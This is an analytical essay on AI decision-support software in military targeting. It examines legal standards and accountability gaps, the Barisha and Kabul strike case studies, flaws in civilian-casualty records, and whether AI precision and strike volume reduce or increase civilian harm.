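Lawyers judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have done at the time. In the Galić case of 2003, the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. An honest mistake can pass this test. If images taken a week before an attack showed an empty barracks, and a family moved in the night before the attack, the commander probably acted reasonably. It is much harder to defend a commander who relied on a ten-year-old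 record but could have requested a new photograph.

The standard matters even more under the US interpretation, which holds that an attack is lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. On Minab, Just Security argues that using years-old data for a fixed site is hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible, because unclassified images showed that the site had been converted to a school. It treats this failure as a violation separate from hitting a civilian building. The argument is strong for a strike planned in advance but would be weaker for a strike on a launcher about to fire, because what is feasible depends partly on the time available.

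A mistake in verification also distorts the assessment of civilian harm. Even if they calculate correctly, officers who wrongly believe that a building is an unoccupied depot will estimate few or no civilian deaths, and the strike will look proportionate.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that AI makes it more tempting to treat proportionality as a calculation. Commanders have long used numerical aids, such as blast-radius calculations and a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a set number of expected civilian deaths that affects who may approve a strike. Suppose a program predicts four civilian deaths and the cutoff is five. Four deaths might be excessive if the target is a courier and acceptable if it is a battery shelling a town, and the cutoff doesn't distinguish between these cases. Someone who approves the strike because four is less than five has not yet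 weighed the expected deaths against the military advantage.

Numbers have advantages that Dorsey says less about. Another officer can check a written estimate against the result, but can't check a feeling that the risk was low. The danger is that the estimate replaces the judgement, which is more likely when the commander has 43 seconds. Dorsey grants that these systems can sometimes help prevent violations, but she is concerned that people treat errors in decision-support software as harmless because they presume that human oversight will correct them. She develops this concern with Marta Bo in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025).

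### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, such as homing missiles that attack targets a person has selected. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The directive can therefore apply to a missile but not to the program that proposed its target. The laws of war still govern the strike, but the directive sets no minimum review time and no rule about independent evidence for targets that software proposes.

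Even for weapons, the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" is in some doubt. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo on AI from January 2026 "apparently removed" it. The directive itself seems to have remained in force, since the House Armed Services Committee later proposed to have the Pentagon revise it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, which an analyst at the Hudson Institute called a "big change".

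Supporters of legislation argue that a directive is too easy to alter. A critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) said the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise one without asking Congress. Just Security reported that five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June. In July, three House members from both parties proposed the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the House bill would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. Commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source.

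That last requirement comes closest to the condition of independent information, but "other than AI" is the wrong test. Human analysts wrote the official record of the Minab school, so a commander could have satisfied the rule by checking that Maven's recommendation agreed with that record. A better rule would require a source that was not used to produce the proposal, and a recent one if the target is a building.

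### Whether anybody is left to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn. Makers can't fully predict how these machines will behave, and operators can't fully control them, so it may be unfair to blame either. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

Decision-support systems escape this argument only to the extent that the person who approves the strike has enough control over the decision to answer for it. A reviewer who has 20 seconds and no evidence except the machine's score has hardly more control over an error than the operator of an autonomous weapon. It would be unfair to hold her fully responsible for missing the error, though she can still answer for agreeing to work that way.

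In practice, too many people may share the responsibility. Each person listed in the table could say, often truthfully, that someone else was supposed to catch the mistake.

| Contributor | What this person can fairly answer for | Evidence an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in charge of a target record | Ignoring a reported change in the building | Messages received, date of the last image checked |
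| Developer or contractor | Omitting a required check or hiding a known fault | Contract, test results, warnings to users |
| Reviewer or lawyer | Approving without opening evidence that was available | Log of files opened and time spent |
| Commander | Setting a pace that made checking impossible, or ignoring warnings | Orders, staffing, alerts received |
| Senior official | Removing staff or tests without replacing the check they provided | Budget decisions, advice given at the time |

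Much of this evidence may not exist. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. If that answer is accurate, investigators could not have established whether a reviewer had trusted the software too much, let alone whether its developers had failed to warn her.

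When an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the human operator closest to the failure. The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island accident and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew misunderstood the situation. Public accounts focused on the mistakes of the operators and pilots, although the design of the automation had contributed to those mistakes.

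A target reviewer can easily become a crumple zone, because her name is on the approval. Fecteau ends his article by saying that AI has intensified the "human responsibility to judge, restrain, and decide at machine speed". People don't judge at machine speed, so it is hard to see how anyone could meet that responsibility. An organisation that asks reviewers to judge that fast has assigned them the blame in advance without giving them the means to avoid it.

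Elish describes a tendency, and a few accidents chosen to illustrate it can't show how often it occurs. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one mid-level officer and reprimanded six others, some of them managers. The person punished most heavily was fairly low in the hierarchy, as Elish would expect, but the agency did not blame him alone.

### Whether command responsibility already covers it

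Many officers and lawyers think that talk of a responsibility gap overlooks a long-standing military rule that commanders answer for what their units do. A commander who chooses to use a program answers for that choice, just as he would for relying on an unreliable scout. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence similarly held that people remain accountable for the results even if they don't oversee every step, because a human authorised the engagement against a target or group of targets.

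This is a persuasive account of duty because it puts responsibility on the person who can change the number of reviewers and the pace of the strikes, rather than on the last analyst to approve a strike. It is weaker as an account of criminal law. In the legal sense, "command responsibility" makes a commander liable for crimes by subordinates that he failed to prevent or punish. If every subordinate made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for which he could be liable.

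Just Security reaches the same conclusion about Minab on slightly different grounds. It says that Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires a commander to have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The statute applies the conscious-disregard test to civilian superiors, while for military commanders it is enough that they should have known. Even this lower standard concerns knowledge of a subordinate's crime, and an outdated database entry is not a crime.

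Direct liability for a war crime is also difficult to prove. The Rome Statute punishes intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects, and Just Security concludes that an error from an outdated record falls well short of this. The UN mission on Iran later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. They may disagree partly about how much fault is necessary, since the Galić judgment accepted recklessness as sufficient for attacks on civilians. Reports that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence also came after the Just Security analysis. These reports make recklessness easier to argue, although the warnings apparently concerned the list in general and did not mention a school.

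Dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, is a more practical charge. A prosecutor needs to show only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. An officer who had to recheck a target and did not could be guilty without intending to hit a school. But the prosecutor has to tie the failure to a particular person, which is difficult when one office keeps the record, another sets the coordinates and a third approves the strike. The article also covers only people in uniform, which would exclude a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency or an engineer at Palantir.

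The state can owe compensation even when no individual is guilty. The United States paid China $28 million for the damage to its embassy in Belgrade, and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. Victims can therefore receive money before investigators divide the blame among a dozen people. But compensation alone gives a commander little reason to slow down, because the money does not come from his budget and the payment need not affect his career.

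Armed forces could close much of the remaining gap in accountability by deciding before a campaign who is responsible for what. Each target record would have a named owner, and the officer who sets the daily number of targets would sign a statement of how many minutes of review that number allows per target. If the figure were 14.4 minutes, a later inquiry could ask that officer why they thought it was enough.

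## Identification at the moment of the strike and the review afterwards

A crew needs positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the target is lawful, before it fires. Software that finds objects in video can help, but finding an object is a narrower task than establishing that it is a lawful target.

### What a detection leaves open

In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Katrina Manson compared object detection to a James Bond chase in which captions such as "motorbike", "vehicle" and "basket" pop up on the screen. The caption "vehicle" can be correct even if the crew does not know who is driving or why.

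Suppose software detects every van on a road at night, with no false alarms, and one van in ten carries fighters. A crew that treated each detection as a target would attack nine vans of civilians for every van of fighters. Better detection couldn't improve that ratio, so the crew would need other evidence, such as where a van came from or whether its passengers are armed.

A crew may know that the people in view belong to an enemy force, or it may conclude from their behaviour that they are about to attack, which the US military calls "hostile intent". Bonnie Docherty, who lectures at Harvard Law School, considers that term "too vague and subjective", according to NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020). A box around a van is not evidence that the people inside belong to an enemy force or are about to attack.

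### Barisha, October 2019

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on his compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Maven's part in the attack became public only through Manson's 2026 book, *Project Maven*.

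Three men were in the van. The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, told NPR that his friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving him home after they had finished work at an olive press. When the first shots hit, the men got out, and one of the cousins collapsed with shrapnel in his legs. Barakat was holding him when a helicopter fired again. Both cousins died, and Barakat lost his right hand and much of the use of his left.

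US Central Command denied harming civilians. Its spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, said that a helicopter had fired warning shots, that the van had accelerated towards it, and that the men had then run towards the compound without raising their hands. Central Command classed them as "enemy combatants", although they had not opened fire and it had no evidence that they were armed.

Urban said the men would not have seemed threatening if they had run away from the compound. But Thomas Gregory, who has studied hundreds of reports of US forces attacking Iraqi civilians, told NPR that soldiers had also fired on people fleeing an area because they looked like fighters trying to escape. Gregory's reports cover only cases with civilian victims, so they can't show how often soldiers misjudge intent overall, but they do show that a frightened person may not be safe running in any direction.

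NPR later sued for the military's confidential 2020 report and obtained a redacted copy. At 11:26 p.m., troops saw the van approach a junction where they had just fought other people. When it turned towards the compound, ground troops were about 344 metres ahead. The van drove 165 metres before an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it. Aerial photographs suggest that it travelled only 15 to 20 metres further before the aircraft hit it. NPR calculated that, at 15 miles an hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

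The speed is an estimate based partly on Barakat's recollection that they were driving slowly. If the van was moving faster, the driver had even less time. At 15 miles an hour, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres before the warning, and would still have been 180 metres from the troops. An earlier warning could have given the driver time to stop and the troops time to see whether he did. The military's report says that troops had fired two earlier volleys to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat said that he and his friends saw no warning of that kind. Dana Pittard, a retired general who had helped lead the campaign against Islamic State, thought the troops were justified in protecting themselves but also found the driver's reaction understandable.

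If Shabibi's account is right, the software made no error, because the van it detected was there. It is unclear how long before the attack the detection came, or whether the commander had other information about the vehicle. People still judged the van hostile, seconds after a firefight. The detection mattered because it brought the van to their attention. It could have reduced the risk of a mistaken strike if they had used the extra notice to warn the driver sooner.

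In another live raid, an early Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen, according to a Lawfare review of Manson's book. Such detections are useful to soldiers, but villagers may hide from armed strangers too, not just fighters. At that stage, more than half of Maven's detections were also wrong about what was there.

Central Command confirmed in 2024 that it was conducting a second review of the Barisha attack. In a statement quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians in its 2019 Baghdadi raid* (2024), it said the review was "nearing the end" and would make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians. The military has never released the result, according to Shabibi.

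### Kabul, August 2021

People watched a car in Kabul for eight hours and still misidentified its driver. On 29 August, three days after a bomber killed 13 American troops and many Afghans at the city's airport, a US strike cell in Qatar was looking for a white Toyota Corolla that intelligence had linked to Islamic State. It followed one driven by Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. A drone fired a missile at the car in the courtyard of his home and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

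The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people for the official review. He found execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. Ahmadi stopped at a suspected Islamic State location and took part in the handover of a computer bag. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* explains that this seemed significant because the airport bomber had used such a bag. Ahmadi also filled large bottles with water for his home, where the supply was unreliable, and the strike cell mistook them for explosives.

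None of these clues was strong evidence. Suppose one white Corolla in 1,000 belonged to the bomber, and a bomber was five times as likely as anyone else to exchange a bag and five times as likely to load heavy containers. If the two clues are independent, a white Corolla whose driver did both would have about a one in 40 chance of being the bomber's. The strike cell had not picked the car at random, but its confidence depended on having matched the intelligence to the right house and car. Said thought the process had probably broken down at this match. Every later clue seemed stronger than it was because the analysts already believed the match.

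Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes that the cell apparently did not know that one of Ahmadi's stops was the office of the American aid organisation that employed him. A list of such offices could have given the cell independent evidence, which more hours of the same video could not. The analysts also reportedly took a man in the courtyard for a combatant because he was with Ahmadi. The man was Ahmadi's cousin and a former US military contractor.

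The rules for this strike reportedly required only "reasonable certainty" about the target and the absence of civilians, while many other drone strikes required "near certainty". A stricter rule might have made the cell wait, although people who have misread every clue in the same direction may also feel nearly certain.

Said's team found that the video showed a child two minutes before the launch. He told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" and that viewers had to be looking hard to notice, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). CIA analysts working elsewhere had reportedly also seen signs of children, but their information did not reach the operators in time. The support teams could send extra context to the strike cell only by secure chat.

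Said's public findings describe failures by people and procedures, and no published evidence shows that AI selected Ahmadi's car. His full report is classified, so outsiders can't rule this out completely. The article on protective emblems suggests that software proposed the target, but this is speculation. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was used in Kabul that month to count the people crowding the airfield.

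Software might have helped with the child, because a program can warn that a small person has entered the courtyard without knowing who the person is. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) describes a Center for Naval Analyses study that divided more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm into misidentification and collateral damage. One use the study proposed for AI was alerting crews to civilians passing through. In Kabul, such an alert would have had to reach the person deciding on the strike within two minutes, and it would not have corrected the belief that Ahmadi was a bomber.

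Dawn's *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10* reports that the review recommended having a "red team" sit with the strike cell and question its conclusions. Such a team could have asked how many ordinary drivers in Kabul would have done the same things as Ahmadi. It would have been less useful at Barisha, where the attack came about a minute after the first sighting at the junction.

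### What assessors can see from the air

Assessors can usually see from aerial images whether a car has burned. They may not be able to tell who was in it, so they tend to start from the identification that led to the attack. If that identification was wrong, an accurate hit on the wrong car looks like a success to them.

After the missile struck in Kabul, officials reported secondary explosions and took them as a sign that the car had carried a bomb. Further analysis found that propane tanks could have caused them. Civilian explosives experts had raised doubts within days, because nearby walls were standing and trees still had leaves. The Pentagon maintained for weeks that the mission had succeeded, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, and changed its position only after journalists traced Ahmadi's movements that day.

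The pilot at Barisha had also reported secondary explosions and inferred that the van carried weapons. The military could not establish in its report what the explosions were. Just Security asks how often crews have counted an exploding gas tank as proof that they had hit a bombmaker. Nobody outside the military can answer this, since most strikes get far less attention from reporters than the one in Kabul.

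Assessors can even be wrong about whether a strike killed its target. The MIT Technology Review opinion article *After 20 years of drone strikes, it's time to admit they've failed* (2021) notes that the US military several times believed it had killed the Taliban leader Khalil ur-Rahman Haqqani, who later appeared in public in Kabul. If those strikes killed anyone, the first reports presumably misidentified one of the dead as Haqqani.

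### How a victim becomes an enemy in the records

A civilian-harm inquiry is supposed to catch such mistakes. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) describes the procedure in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026). Staff first look for a US operation that matches the reported time and place. If they find one, people who were not directly involved weigh the evidence and decide whether the operation "more likely than not" harmed civilians. A command can reopen the case if new information turns up.

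The count leaves out civilians who have lost their legal protection by taking part in hostilities. This exclusion is reasonable in law, but it makes the count depend on the original identification. At Barisha, the main evidence that the men were enemies was the troops' impression of them that night. An analyst recommended that officials write a secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were fighters. Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it, and apparently never contacted Barakat.

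Estrin's *Documents show flaws in Pentagon's claim that U.S. spared civilians* reports an objection from Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon lawyer, that the review confused whether the troops had acted reasonably with whether they had been right. In the Kabul case, Said treated these as separate questions. He called the strike an "honest mistake" and accepted that all ten victims were civilians. Central Command could likewise clear the troops of wrongdoing at Barisha and still record the cousins as civilians, or at least as men whose status nobody had established.

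Adult men are especially likely to be wrongly counted as combatants. Human Rights Watch (2022) criticised a US review of another strike in Syria that had apparently classed every adult male as a combatant, whatever he was doing. In Somalia, the US military had long acknowledged that a strike near El Burr in April 2018 killed a woman and a child. It added a teenage boy only in 2025, after outside groups sent information and reviewers studied the strike video with new methods. The record was therefore wrong for about seven years, though one case proves little about general practice.

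### Why the military doubts outside counts

The Pentagon gives several reasons for its lower figures. Outside groups may rely on press reports that are incomplete or inaccurate, and an enemy can spread false claims. Some reports lack the exact time or place, so staff can't connect them to a US strike. Military reviewers can also consult flight plans, strike video and intelligence that outsiders never see.

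These are fair points, and a group that counts casualties from a distance will make mistakes. But the extra intelligence helps only if it is correct. Reviewers who judge a strike by the information that led to it may repeat any error in it, and a neighbour or an employer may know better than they do who the dead man was.

The Barisha reviewers also complained that photographs from NPR and the monitoring group Airwars had no metadata, the information in an image file about when and where the picture was taken. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* calls this standard nearly impossible to meet, because many social media services strip metadata from shared pictures. Its author works for Airwars and so has an interest in the dispute. Still, Airwars found no request for metadata in 93 earlier queries from military reviewers.

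The American campaign in Yemen in 2025 allows a more direct comparison. The Pentagon accepts 153 civilian deaths in three incidents, while Airwars counted at least 224 in at least 30. For a strike in Sanaa, the military counted five dead and the initial Airwars report three or four. For the port of Ras Isa, the military counted 80 and Airwars at least 84, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The counts for these two strikes nearly agree, so much of the overall gap probably comes from incidents the military has not accepted. The military and Airwars may agree less closely on those incidents, since the accepted cases are likely to be the best documented.

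Airwars had referred all three accepted cases to the military. The units involved did not visit the sites or interview witnesses in Yemen because the area was contested, so they relied partly on the kind of outside reporting the Pentagon treats with caution. The Pentagon's annual report is also inconsistent about the third incident, in Saada. A table lists 68 dead and 47 injured, but the text reverses the numbers. The total of 153 matches the table.

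Fifteen other Yemen incidents were still under assessment in February 2026. One official told The Intercept (*Total Whitewash*, 2026) that this backlog "doesn't bode well for the war in Iran". In May, the head of Central Command told senators that there was one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, and that the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Because the United States had so little ability to check such reports, the single investigation does not indicate how many strikes harmed civilians.

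### When a wrong record returns as training data

Developers can use records of past strikes to train new software. The Barisha record would do little harm to a program that only finds vehicles, because the van was a van regardless of who was inside. The danger is greater with software that learns which people or vehicles behave like enemies.

Suppose a force attacks 100 vans, of which 80 carry fighters and 20 carry civilians. Inquiries recognise five of the 20 mistakes. The records then list 95 enemy vans, although 15 of them carried civilians. A commander who trusted the records would calculate an error rate of 5%, when the true rate was 20%.

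If many of those 15 drivers had sped up after warning shots, a program trained on the records would learn to treat speeding up as a sign of hostility. It would give the next frightened driver a higher score, and a test based on the same records would not reveal the error. The records would also contain few examples of innocent drivers to correct it, because nobody investigates the vans that a force lets pass.

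No published evidence shows that this has happened with Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that developers trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the campaign in Somalia, but that doesn't mean they took labels such as "enemy" from strike reports. People who score phone data or patterns of movement have more reason to use such labels, since they need examples of known militants.

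Armed forces could prevent much of this by keeping separate records of why a crew attacked someone and what an inquiry later found about that person, and by allowing "unknown" as an answer. Developers would leave the unknown cases out of training. They would also need to know which data sets used each record. Otherwise, a correction like the one at El Burr would never reach software trained before the correction was made. The civilian-harm database that the Pentagon abandoned in 2025 might have helped.

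The Intercept reported that the AI assistant from the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. But if such an assistant works from old strike records, somebody still has to correct those records.

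## What "precision" means and whether AI improves it

Defenders of AI in targeting often argue that it makes attacks more precise and so protects civilians. "Precise" can mean that a weapon lands where somebody aimed it, that staff correctly identified what it hits, that few civilians die in each strike, or that few civilians die in the whole campaign. An army can achieve any one of these and still fail at the next. (The precision that engineers report in tests is one measure of correct identification.)

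### Four meanings of precision

Engineers usually measure how accurately weapons land by circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half of them fall. For American B-17 bombers in 1943 it was about 1,200 feet, according to *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, a Substack essay by benvanroo that defends AI in targeting. Destroying one power plant took 108 bombers and 648 bombs. Modern guided bombs land within metres of the aim point.

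AI has improved this kind of precision for cheap drones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The drone no longer needs a constant radio link, which the enemy can jam, or a highly skilled pilot.

Accurate weapons do not help if the staff have chosen the wrong building, as they did in Minab and Belgrade. In Belgrade, better guidance would only have made the bombs more certain to hit the Chinese embassy.

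A strike on a correctly identified target can still kill many people. RUSI's commentary on Gaza distinguishes a precise weapon, which is likely to hit its intended target, from a discriminate strike, which hits nothing else. A 2,000-pound bomb with a guidance kit is precise, but its lethal radius is hundreds of metres. In a disputed account cited by RUSI, +972 Magazine alleges that Israeli commanders could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, and more than 100 to kill a senior militant commander.

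With tolls like these, better identification saves relatively few people. In a hypothetical campaign, an army bombs 1,000 men at home, 100 of whom are civilians it has mistaken for fighters. Each bomb also kills five neighbours, so 5,100 civilians die. If new software halves the number of mistaken identities, 5,050 die, only 1% fewer. To save most of the others, the army would have to use smaller bombs, strike at a different place or time, or call off some attacks.

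Finally, an army can kill few civilians per strike but many in total. For example, an army that carries out 50 strikes and kills an average of two civilians per strike kills 100. Another that carries out 2,000 strikes and kills an average of one civilian for every four strikes kills 500. The second army could truthfully say that it killed one-eighth as many civilians per strike, although it killed five times as many in total.

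### Whether AI identifies targets better than people

The argument that AI precision protects civilians has three premises: AI identifies targets better than people do, commanders use the improvement to spare civilians, and the number of strikes does not rise enough to cancel the gain.

The best support for the claim about identification is benvanroo's argument that people make many of their mistakes when they have too much to read. In research that benvanroo cites, Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses repeatedly found misidentification, outdated intelligence and poor damage estimates behind civilian casualties, and benvanroo blames these errors on overload. If that is right, software that can compare a target record with hundreds of images and public documents should catch some of them.

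Defenders also point to self-driving cars. According to benvanroo, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than would be expected of human drivers. People still tend to blame the technology when one of these cars is in an accident, and Albergotti expects them to react the same way to military AI even if it proves safer overall.

The comparison shows that software can outperform people at a dangerous task and that the public may judge it by a few memorable failures, but it is weak evidence about targeting. Soldiers hide launchers and build decoys, while other road users don't normally disguise their vehicles to fool a Waymo car. Waymo can also calculate its crashes per mile, because a crash leaves damage, witnesses and usually an insurance claim. Targeting errors are harder to count, because an army that kills the wrong man may record him as an enemy and never discover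 the mistake.

The few published accuracy figures for targeting software are mostly unfavourable. Maven did worse than human analysts in the old Pentagon data. According to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, an experimental US Air Force system in 2021 was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its stated confidence was 90%. A general described it as "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

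AI has improved a great deal since 2021, so these results are weak evidence about the best current software. A current model could plausibly be better than a tired analyst at noticing that a "naval store" has a playground. It may still be no better at judging whether a man in a video is a fighter, because the video may not contain the evidence.

### Whether commanders use the gain to protect civilians

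An army whose software makes its analysts twice as productive can check each target twice as thoroughly, or it can propose twice as many. Planning software gives commanders a similar choice. As RUSI notes, it could quickly show how many civilians different weapons and locations would endanger, which might lead a commander to use a smaller bomb or cancel the strike. It could also help a commander find the fastest way to work through a list of targets.

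Some commanders have good reasons to prioritize protecting civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes the plan to reduce civilian harm that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved in 2022, which built on his predecessors' work. Austin argued that the professionalism needed to prevent civilian harm also made American forces more effective. An officer who agrees will want software that finds mistakes, even if that shortens the target list.

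Supporters of Israel make a similar claim about the war in Gaza. JINSA's *Israeli-deployed AI in Gaza likely helps IDF reduce civilian casualties, expert says* names Gospel and Lavender as the main AI tools helping Israel avoid unnecessary civilian deaths. This is one expert's opinion, and RUSI's commentary concluded nearly the opposite, that Israel had used AI "not to refine targeting, but to expand and expedite its target cycle". The journalist Yuval Abraham, quoted in Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, goes further, saying AI let Israel achieve "the effective results of carpet bombing" while still appearing to use data to attack chosen targets.

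American officials have mostly praised AI for its speed. A report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with Admiral Brad Cooper's statement in March 2026 that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. By then the Pentagon had cut most of the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. The Pentagon could have used the time saved to check targets more carefully, but the cuts left fewer people to do so.

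This premise therefore depends more on policy than on software. It could be true of one army and false of another that bought the same product, and it could stop being true of an army if a new minister changed the policy.

### The volume effect

If AI makes each strike less likely to be wrong but also lets an army carry out more strikes, the number of wrong strikes can still rise.

| | Strikes | Share that are wrong | Wrong strikes |
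|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new software | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Fewer errors, same number of strikes | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Fewer errors, twice as many strikes | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Fewer errors, ten times as many strikes | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

In the last row, the software has halved the error rate, but wrong strikes have risen from 10 to 50. Wrong strikes are no lower than before once the total number of strikes has been multiplied by the old error rate divided by the new one, here 10% / 5% = 2.

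An increase in strikes can cancel a small reduction in the error rate. benvanroo estimates that a language model reduces targeting errors by 5–8%, but calls this estimate rough. If 3–5% of targeting decisions lead to civilian casualties, as benvanroo assumes, the model would prevent about two to four such incidents per 1,000 decisions. But if the army then carried out 9% more strikes, even an 8% reduction would be cancelled. benvanroo accepts that greater precision can lead politicians to authorise more strikes, and proposes measuring both errors per strike and total errors, and holding decision-makers responsible for both.

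The number of strikes probably won't always grow so much, because an army has a limited supply of aircraft and munitions, and its enemy has a limited number of naval bases. More strikes may also replace something worse. If 1,000 air strikes in a month prevent a year of shelling, 50 wrong strikes might be less terrible than the shelling. But that would have to be shown for a particular war, since the enemy may keep fighting after the strikes.

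In Shereshevsky's illustration, people working without AI might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might produce 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If an army attacked all of them and wanted no more than ten wrong strikes, its error rate could not exceed one in 1,825.

The danger Shereshevsky describes would exist even if AI made no errors. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often spared some because they lacked the staff to find them all. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that AI removes this limit, so an army could destroy far more without breaking any rule. As one remedy, they consider allowing AI-assisted strikes that harm civilians only when the target is high-value. This would curb the attacks on junior fighters that become possible when finding targets takes little work, but states would have to agree on what counts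 as high value, and an enemy might respond by moving more of its forces among civilians.

Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical and leaves open whether an army determined to destroy as much as possible would be much more restrained without AI. Reports from Iran do show how large an AI-supported campaign can be. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes there. If only 1% of those 13,500 strikes had been wrong, that would be 135 strikes.

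### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a wartime test of these premises comes from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle air base in December 2017. In an analysis that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's introduction with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The deaths per strike are calculated from its figures.

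| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19 of the 79 deaths.

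Even that part may be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would still appear roughly one time in four. The figures are therefore much better evidence that strikes increased than that each strike became more dangerous to civilians.

The other difficulty is that the rules changed shortly before the software arrived. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that US forces could then kill anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab. For most of Barack Obama's presidency, they could attack only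 suspected members who seemed to threaten the United States.

These changes alone could have produced both more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that strikes were infrequent from 2011 until the directive, then increased dramatically. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's number. Maven was in Somalia for only the last weeks of that period, so it cannot explain most of the rise.

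Shabibi also mentions other changes, such as letting officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and using more private contractors. He accepts that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

A fairer analysis would start in March 2017 and compare the nine months that had looser rules but no Maven with the period that followed. The "before" figures in the published analysis mix those months with about 15 months of stricter rules. Nine months may include too few strikes for a firm answer, but the main change in the rules would no longer distort the result.

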